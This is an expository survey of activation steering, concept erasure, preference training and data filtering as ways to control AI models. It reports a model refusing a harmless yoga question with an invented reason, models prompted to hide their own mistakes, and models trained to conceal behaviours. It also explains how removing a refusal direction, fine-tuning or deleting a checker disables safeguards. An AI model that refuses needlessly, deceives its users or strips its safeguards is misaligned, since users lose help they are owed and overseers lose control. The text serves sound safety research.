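The standard method compares a model's activations on texts that show a behaviour with its activations on texts that don't. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited in later papers under the name Rimsky) used multiple-choice questions for this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. One question was whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "A" for consenting and "B" for refusing. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "A" and once by "B", so that the two texts differed in a single token.

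They then ran the model on both texts, recorded the activation at one layer at the position of the answer letter, and subtracted one activation from the other. The average of these differences over all $N$ questions is the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(q_i, \text{with}) - h_\ell(q_i, \text{without})\right]$$

Here $h_\ell(q_i, \text{with})$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for question $q_i$ followed by the answer that shows the behaviour. Anything the two texts share, such as the topic, mostly cancels in the subtraction. If answer A shows the behaviour in about half the questions, the difference between the answer letters averages out too.

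To steer, the operator adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at the chosen layer while the model writes:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

A positive $a$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, give these activations:

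| Question | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The average difference is $v = (2, 0)$. If the model has the activation (4, 3) while answering a user, then $a = -1$ changes it to (2, 3) and $a = -0.5$ changes it to (3, 3). Neither changes the second coordinate.

No single question gives this vector. Question 1 alone would also have moved the second coordinate, and question 3 alone would have given half the push, which is why Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Adding a fixed vector can also push an activation too far. If the activation is already at (1, 3), subtracting $v$ gives (−1, 3), whose first coordinate is lower than in any of the examples. Such an activation may never have occurred in training, so the model's later layers may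 handle it badly.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers choose both by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer in turn, and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, layer 13 and its neighbours worked best for all seven behaviours they tested. The activations for the two kinds of answer didn't separate until about a third of the way through the network, so a vector from an earlier layer captures little of the difference between them. When they added the layer-13 vector at other layers instead, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest the model has already used the information by then.

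With the layer fixed, they varied the steering strength and found that high values made the text worse. Li and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. As they strengthened a vector for truthfulness, the model more often answered "I have no comment", which is never false but rarely useful. Their combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell. They had no theory that predicted the best strength and advised users to find their own.

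The search for the best layers has to start over for each new model. Herbster and colleagues got their best results at layers 26 and 29 of 80 in one model and at layer 32 of 64 in another.

Even so, making a vector is quick. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics card, compared with ten minutes on two cards to fine-tune the same model on 1,000 questions. The difference is modest at this small scale, and the five minutes don't include the search for a layer. Steering saves more work when compared with full preference training, which needs many human judgements. Unlike the image methods, steering by a fixed vector also adds almost nothing to the running time. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token with and without it.

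### The founding methods

The methods that established the field differ mainly in how they find a direction and where they add it.

Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, needs only one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It takes the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts and adds it near the start of the user's prompt, which affects the text that follows. When they used the method to steer GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, toward weddings, more than 90 percent of its continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2 percent without steering. The results were weaker on a more practical task, reducing toxicity. The method lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, another open model, from 0.134 to 0.112, and the text became less fluent. Turner and colleagues also had to try different prompt pairs, and they list some that failed.

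Li and colleagues steered individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. They trained a small classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones. Most heads did little better than chance, but the best reached 83 percent. They kept the 48 best heads and shifted the output of each one towards its average for true answers:

$$a_h' = a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

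In this formula $a_h$ is the head's output, $\theta_h$ is the direction, $\sigma_h$ is how much the outputs normally vary along it, and the strength $\alpha$ was 15. On Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The choice of direction seems to matter, since in a control experiment on plain LLaMA, random directions raised the score only from 30.5 to 31.2 percent, while the averaged direction raised it to 42.3. Li and colleagues also noted that a developer could write the same shift permanently into the model's bias terms (constants that each layer adds anyway). The shift would then be a change to the weights, but the output would be identical.

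Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one, and steered chat models that had already had preference training instead of models that only continue text. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector raised the average probability of the answer that accepted correction or change from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy was harder to control. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. In free-form answers from the 7B model, though, the sycophancy vector worked in both directions.

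Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed studying concepts such as honesty through patterns of activity across many neurons, instead of tracing the connections between individual ones. Steering was half of this programme, and the other half was reading a concept from the activations. To read a concept, they used a template to ask the model how much of the concept each text contained, recorded the activations and fitted a direction to them. This can work even without labels showing which texts are honest. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

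Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Many of these directions, called features, match recognisable concepts, and an operator can add one to the activations like any other steering vector. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, which then described itself as the bridge. Training an autoencoder takes substantial work, but people can reuse the trained network for many tasks, as Wang and colleagues explain, and several research groups have published theirs. However, an operator can steer only those concepts for which the autoencoder has found a feature.

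More recent methods choose the steering direction to suit the input. Wang and colleagues' method sorts examples of true and false answers into clusters and computes a direction from each false cluster to a matching true one. While the model runs, the method picks the direction that best fits the current activation. Across six models, this improved the combined TruthfulQA score by an average of 9.9 percent over the best method with a single fixed direction.

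### The refusal direction

A finding about refusal, which developers deliberately train into models, did the most to make simple steering look credible for safety. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they collected activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply, which produced many candidate vectors. They tested these on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

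Adding this vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This test is crude, but examples like the yoga answer show that the models were really refusing and inventing reasons to do so. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests.

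Supporters of steering found this striking because refusal comes from a developer's safety training, yet one vector, computed from 256 instructions, could be used to increase it on demand. The result also fits the complaint that such training is shallow. However, one direction may not fully explain refusal, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

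### Repairing a misaligned model

If training is brittle, steering might correct a model's behaviour when training fails. Herbster and colleagues tested this on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They made the models misbehave with malicious system prompts (instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts), then tried to restore good behaviour with steering alone.

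In the honesty test, the system prompt told the model that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. An affected user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Leaving out the mistake counted as dishonest. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios to find the direction and 112 others to test it. In the second test, the malicious prompt made the model dismissive towards people in emotional distress. They used 50 user messages to find the direction and 40 to test it.

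They found each direction by training a classifier to separate the activations of good and bad responses. The result was usually close to the plain difference of means, but the classifier also supplies a threshold between good and bad. They used this threshold to compare three ways of steering:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering moves only the tokens below the threshold, all to one chosen value.
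- Mirror steering reflects each token below the threshold to the other side, so tokens that are further off get a larger push.

For example, suppose that honest responses average 5 along the honesty direction and dishonest ones 1, with the threshold at 3. At moderate strength, the three methods would move tokens as follows:

| Starting value | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
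| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Only uniform steering changes the token that was already honest. The settings that worked best in practice were much stronger than these. For honesty, uniform steering added four times the gap between the two averages, and target steering aimed 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average.

Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and, separately, for coherence, meaning fluent, grammatical and logically ordered text. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the most honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90 percent of normal coherence. Each cell below gives the score for the trait, followed by the score for coherence:

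| Model and trait | Good prompt | Malicious prompt | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 / 95 | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 / 95 | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 / 95 | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

Compassion recovered most of the way, and coherence fell by at most 7 points. Honesty recovered less, with mirror steering closing only 55 percent of the gap in Llama and 37 percent in Qwen, although Herbster and colleagues describe the traits as restored to near-aligned levels. These scores may slightly overstate how well steering works, because they come from the same sweep the researchers used to pick the settings.

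The coherence scores don't capture all of the damage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama normally scored 82.2 percent. Honesty steering lowered this to 78.9 with the mirror method, about 69 with the uniform method and 65.8 with the target method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the drop to 65.8 to the way the target method treats ordinary text. In Llama, such text often falls below the honesty threshold, so the method changes tokens that don't need correcting. Qwen didn't have this problem. Steering Llama therefore involved a tradeoff between increasing honesty and preserving abilities. Uniform steering also caused problems in long conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, Llama's coherence declined and the share of repeated phrases within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 percent, while Llama stayed stable with mirror steering.

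The scores above come from steering every token, including those in the malicious prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that the model wrote, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 to 42. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from weakening the malicious instruction before the model begins its answer.

An operator who can steer a model can usually rewrite its system prompt too, so this test mainly stands in for misalignment from other sources. Herbster and colleagues therefore tested the same honesty vector in settings where nobody had told the model to lie about a mistake. In a version of the party game Among Us, in which hidden impostors deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with the target method and to 80 percent with the mirror method. They also tried the vector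 on models from the AuditBench benchmark, which are trained to hide a particular behaviour. An automated investigator using the vector uncovered the behaviour in 83 to 91 percent of cases, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering.

In the most direct test of whether steering can repair bad training, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama on risky financial data to produce emergent misalignment. This lowered its score on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Honesty steering with a vector taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4 percent with the target method and 74.6 percent with the mirror method, both well above the score before fine-tuning. Steering only partly reversed the wider misbehaviour. Fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent, and steering reduced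 it to 24.2 percent with the target method and 20.8 percent with the mirror method.

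## The case for changing the model or its training data instead

In Herbster and colleagues' last test, steering repaired part of the damage from bad training, but only while it was running. A steered model keeps the unwanted ability, and whoever runs the model can delete the code that suppresses it. Critics of steering would therefore rather change the model itself, or keep it from learning the ability in the first place.

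### Who controls the computation

In a hosted service, the operator keeps the weights on its own computers and users only send prompts and receive results, so they can look for a prompt that gets around the steering but can't switch it off. With published weights, users run the model themselves and decide what other code runs with it, so they can leave the steering out. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily users could disable Stable Diffusion's image checker by citing an August 2022 tutorial on removing it, which takes five seconds according to the tutorial's title.

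Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that users can remove Safe Latent Diffusion, or a sparse autoencoder attached to an image generator, and restore the original behaviour. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No Safe Dose* that, when the weights are public, changes made during training last longer. The argument is much weaker for a hosted service, where only the operator can remove the steering.

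### Training a model to imitate guidance

Concept erasure makes the suppression part of the weights. It differs from machine unlearning, which, as Xie and colleagues explain, tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues called their erasure method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It aims for a model that gives each picture $x$ its original probability divided by a penalty:

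$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The denominator contains the probability that the picture shows the concept $c$, so pictures that clearly show it become less likely. The strength $\eta$ sets how much less. Applying Bayes' rule and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

$$e_{\text{new}}(\text{concept}) \leftarrow e_{\text{old}}(\text{none}) - \eta\,[e_{\text{old}}(\text{concept}) - e_{\text{old}}(\text{none})]$$

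The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. Suppose that in one coordinate the original model predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 for "nudity". With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.10. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.20, ordinary guidance at $s = 7.5$ gives $0.20 + 7.5 \times (0.10 - 0.20) = -0.55$, compared with 0.95 from the original model. The word "nudity" now pushes the picture away from nudity, with no extra code at inference time.

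Training requires only the concept's name. At each of 1,000 steps, the model being trained produces a partly denoised picture of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept's name and once without it, and the two predictions are combined into a target. The weights of the model being trained are then adjusted to reduce the squared distance between its own noise prediction and the target.

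The effect depends on which layers are changed. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which connect the picture to the prompt, mainly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits removing an artist's style. Many prompts evoke nudity without mentioning it, so the researchers changed the other layers to remove it. When they changed those layers to remove Van Gogh's style, they also weakened other painters' styles somewhat.

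On the I2P prompts, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 from the erased version. In a small study of artistic styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a given artist. Imitations averaged 3.21 with no intervention, 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 after erasure.

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning partly reversed safety edits in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX. Gandikota and colleagues therefore went too far when they wrote that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. Anyone can get around the erasure of Stable Diffusion 1.4 even more easily by downloading the original weights. To protect published weights, a developer has to erase the concept before the first release.

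### Editing the weights with a formula

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, needs no training steps at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the matrices that carry the prompt's vectors into the cross-attention layers. Given a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve, they look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

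Each $c$ is the embedding of a concept's name. The target $v_i^*$ is what the old matrix produced for a harmless substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for "nudity". The second sum penalises changes to everything in $P$. Because the matrix acts linearly, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

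Computing the solution takes less than a minute, but the result is a compromise. Suppose one row of a toy matrix is (4, 2), and the edit should lower its output for an artist at (1, 0) from 4 to 1 while preserving its outputs of 2 for (0, 1) and 6 for (1, 1). No row can meet all three targets. The formula gives (2, 3), whose outputs are 2, 3 and 5, so each one misses its target by 1. The edit only partly removes the artist, and it changes both of the concepts it should have preserved.

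The method worked well for erasing up to about 100 artists. FID was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 after 100 erasures and 72.40 after 500. By then, the pictures had also stopped matching their prompts.

### Folding steering into the weights

Some forms of steering can become weight changes directly. To remove a concept from an activation $h$, an operator can subtract the part that lies along a direction $s$ of length 1. If $h$ comes from a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, then

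$$h - s\,(s^T h) = (I - s s^T)\,W x$$

The operator can therefore replace $W$ with $(I - s s^T)W$ once and never steer again. For example, let $s = (1, 0)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - s s^T)\,W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old matrix maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which steering would then project to (0, 3). The new matrix gives (0, 3) directly. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, point out that changing the matrix this way adds no running time and works in both language models and image generators. They also prove that, for activations with zero mean and unit covariance, this projection is the smallest linear change that removes every linear correlation with the concept.

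Rules that treat inputs differently, such as mirror steering, which moves only the tokens below a threshold, don't fit into a single matrix. Guidance isn't a matrix operation on one layer either, so ESD has to train the model to imitate it.

Kumar and colleagues' method also falls between steering a model and changing it. All information from the text encoder must pass through a layer that they replace with a small network, which imitates the layer using a dictionary of features, much like a sparse autoencoder. Then they disable the features for the unwanted concept. Users can't simply remove this network, because the generator needs it to read the prompt, but someone who has the original layer could put it back.

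Changing a model's weights doesn't show that the model has lost an ability. Folding a steering projection into a weight matrix, for example, leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Users can no longer switch the steering off, which is valuable when the weights are public, but the change suppresses the concept exactly as well as steering at inference time did.

### Training the erasure against attacks

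An erased model may pass tests with ordinary prompts and still draw the concept when someone searches for the right wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built that search into the training. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between attack and defence. The attack looks for a prompt $c^*$, close to the concept's name, that makes the erased model behave as the original did:

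$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'} \lVert e_{\text{new}}(c') - e_{\text{old}}(\text{concept}) \rVert^2$$

The defence then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{ESD}}(c^*) + \gamma\,\lVert e_{\text{new}}(r) - e_{\text{old}}(r) \rVert^2$$

The first term is ESD's squared distance from its target, with the adversarial prompt in place of the concept's name. The second penalizes the model for departing from its old predictions on harmless prompts $r$, drawn from a list of 243 prompts such as "a photo of" some object. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two. Without the second term, training against attacks worsened FID from 18.18 to 26.48.

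Zhang and colleagues got their best results by training the text encoder instead of the denoising network. This gave an FID of 19.34, and attacks on the nudity erasure succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for ESD. The trained encoder also worked when they plugged it into related generators. But training took roughly 22 hours on one graphics card, at about 79 seconds for each of 1,000 iterations. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, have since reduced the time for a robust erasure to four minutes by using the text encoder's representation of the concept to guide the search.

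### Preference training without a reward model

The language-model counterpart is preference training. In the standard method, developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward while keeping it close to a reference model, usually the version they started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning.

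Their method, known as DPO, assumes that people prefer an answer $y_w$ to another answer $y_l$ with a probability that depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question. For any reward, there is a best model under the drift penalty, and the mathematics also works in reverse, so that the model determines the reward. If $\rho(y)$ is the answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model, then

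$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The strength of the drift penalty is $\beta$. The term with $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the question and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a loss that contains only the two models' probabilities, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

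The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.5$ the bracket is $0.5 \log 4 = \log 2$, $\sigma$ is 2/3 and the loss is about 0.41.

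Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on the weights. In the example, the pair's influence falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/3. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. The finished model runs without the reference model and at normal speed.

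### Leaving the material out of the training data

Neither erasure nor preference training guarantees that the model has lost what it knew. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning the material at all, and the best evidence that this can last comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In another, they first used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents, which added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

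The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects but scored at chance level on the harder of two tests of the knowledge that had been filtered out. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, whereas attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, and no defence in the study withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning.

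The evidence for image generators is less encouraging. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator on about 8 million pictures, varying the share that were unsafe, and tested it mostly on prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures. With 9.6 percent unsafe training pictures, 26.4 percent of the outputs were unsafe. With 1.2 percent, the natural share in their data, 20.6 percent of the outputs were unsafe, and with none, 16.6 percent still were. Discarding every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged lowered this only to 13.6 percent. The filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

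Further training weakened the benefit. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the cleanest model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, the unsafe share of its images rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It was still safer than the models trained on more unsafe pictures, whose rates also rose. The results probably differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because a language model can't easily infer an obscure laboratory finding, whereas an image generator can combine harmless things from its training pictures into a harmful scene. The training pictures strongly affected how much nudity and sexual content the models produced, but hardly affected hate and self-harm.

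Pictures of unwanted concepts also help a model learn useful things, so *Pristine Models* (2026) trains on all the data instead of filtering it. Its method is meant to keep the unsafe knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Friedrich and colleagues saw no loss of quality from filtering, but only about one picture in eighty in their original data was unsafe. A developer who wanted to exclude every celebrity, cartoon character and weapon might have to discard much more.

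### What changing the weights costs

Erasure often damages other concepts. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and had an image classifier identify what the generator drew. Recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent on average, and recognition of the other nine from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. After the removal of French horns, it was only 49.4 percent for the others. Churches proved hard to erase, as the model sometimes just left off the crosses. For nudity, the damage grew quickly with the strength $\eta$:

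| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing one word can also miss much of the concept. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that erasing "nudity" with ESD strongly changed the model's noise prediction for "naked" but had little effect on its predictions for "sexual" or "erotic". Covering more of the concept tends to do more harm elsewhere. When Yin and colleagues searched with twice as many adversarial prompts, their erasure became slightly more robust, but the pictures became slightly worse.

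Each new concept needs another round of training or another edit, and filtering a finished model's data means retraining it from scratch. Retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota and colleagues, and the retrained model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts.

Because a weight change affects every user, an operator who has erased nudity can't restore it for a medical illustrator without running a second copy of the model. Filtering training data is a little more flexible in a hosted language model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let trusted users consult a database of the missing knowledge, since the model can use information retrieved from it.

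### What developers say they do

The makers of Stable Diffusion first relied on an output filter. They filtered the training data for version 2.0, then filtered it less aggressively for version 2.1 after some users complained that the filtering made the pictures worse.

Later practice is harder to establish. Friedrich, who works at Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, and colleagues tested 17 open image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed level while depictions of self-harm increased, which would make sense if developers filter sexual material and do little about other categories. But some developers aim only to prevent illegal content, and a more capable model may score worse simply because it draws everything more convincingly. The researchers call on developers to be more open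 about which safeguards they use.

Language-model developers have been similarly vague. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

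## The case for steering as one safeguard among several

Training rarely removes an unwanted behaviour completely. Even after the strictest filtering that Friedrich and colleagues tried, their generator produced some unsafe pictures. Some researchers therefore want to keep the training and add steering to deal with what it misses. Because steering can damage harmless outputs, they want it to act only where the output needs correcting.

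Schramowski and colleagues hold this view of image generators. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues argue that what counts as harmful for a language model depends on the setting. Medical advice may be harmful in some products, but a medical chatbot has to give it. An operator whose needs differ from the developer's can use steering to add or remove a rule without retraining the model.

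### Guidance on a model trained on filtered data

Schramowski and colleagues followed up their test for nationality bias by trying guidance on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. Filtering reduced this bias, but less than guidance did on the unfiltered version 1.4. Filtering and guidance together gave the best results.

This isn't a clean comparison, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, and Schramowski and colleagues present the combination as a promising subject for further work. The result also may not hold for much stricter filtering, since guidance relies on what the model has learned about the concept. For sensitive uses, such as a generator for children, Schramowski and colleagues recommend adding a checker on the finished pictures as a third layer, even with guidance at its strongest setting.

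### Checking the activations before steering

Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector made models refuse even harmless requests, such as the one about yoga. Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering, checks the model's activations first and adds the vector only if they meet a condition:

$$h' = h + f\,a\,v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h,\ \operatorname{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

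As before, $v$ is the steering vector and $a$ its strength. The condition vector $c$ represents a type of prompt, $\operatorname{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and that part. For example, if $c = (1, 0)$ and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.7, the activation (4, 3) has the part (4, 0) along $c$. The cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the method adds the steering vector. For (3, 4) the cosine is 0.6, and the activation stays unchanged. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection. Once a prompt meets the condition, steering stays on for the rest of the answer.

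To make the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection. They averaged the activations over each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They then searched for the combination of layer, threshold and comparison (above or below) that best separated the two kinds of prompt. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the best combination was layer 7 and steering when the similarity was *below* 0.048. The condition vector therefore separates harmful from harmless prompts but doesn't necessarily point towards harm.

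They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, steered | Harmless, before | Harmless, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4 percent of the harmful prompts and 3 percent of the harmless ones. The steered models came close to these rates without any change to their weights. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, like the harmless examples used to build the check, and most Alpaca instructions are clearly harmless. The low refusal rates on them are therefore weak evidence of how the steered models would handle questions that only sound dangerous.

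Operators can combine several conditions into rules. Lee and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, which already refused many requests about crime and hate speech, and made it refuse legal and health questions too. They also reversed the comparison in a check so that a model answered only health questions and refused everything else, including categories they hadn't used to build the check, such as gambling and malware. This worked less well when the permitted topic resembled others, as legal opinions do. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others sometimes interfered with one another.

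Several image methods from 2026 have similar gates. An operator could also use such a check to block an answer instead of steering it.

### Steering while the model trains

Developers can also use steering to make training safer. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2025 using persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding a persona vector requires only a description of the trait in ordinary words. A language model answers questions with instructions either to show the trait or to avoid it, and the vector is again the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

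In preventative steering, the developer *adds* the vector for the unwanted trait at every step of fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. Suppose a model's activation along the trait direction is 1, and a value of 5 would fit some bad training data best. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the activation up towards 5. If the developer adds 4, the total is already 5, so training leaves the model's own activation at 1. If the developer adds 6, the total is 7, so training pushes the model's own activation down to −1. Once the vector is removed, the model shows less of the trait than it did before fine-tuning. The finished model runs without any intervention, so this is a form of training-time alignment, even though it uses a steering vector.

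Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the idea independently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on answers that recommended things like psychological manipulation. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model for "evil" from 0 to 100. On moderately bad data, the score was 34.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.3 with preventative steering. On very bad data, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely helped, so the vector's direction matters. The method could also weaken a trait that a model already had. When Grant and colleagues trained an already "evil" model on more of the same data, its score was 61 points lower with steering than without.

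Stronger steering gave more protection but also interfered with learning a harmless habit. Grant and colleagues wrote every bad answer in capital letters to see whether a model could learn the capitals without the malice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99.4 percent of the output was in capitals, compared with 50.8 percent at the steering strength that gave the results above. Higher strengths blocked almost all of the malice and the capitals with it. The method also did little to reduce hallucination (making things up), where the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

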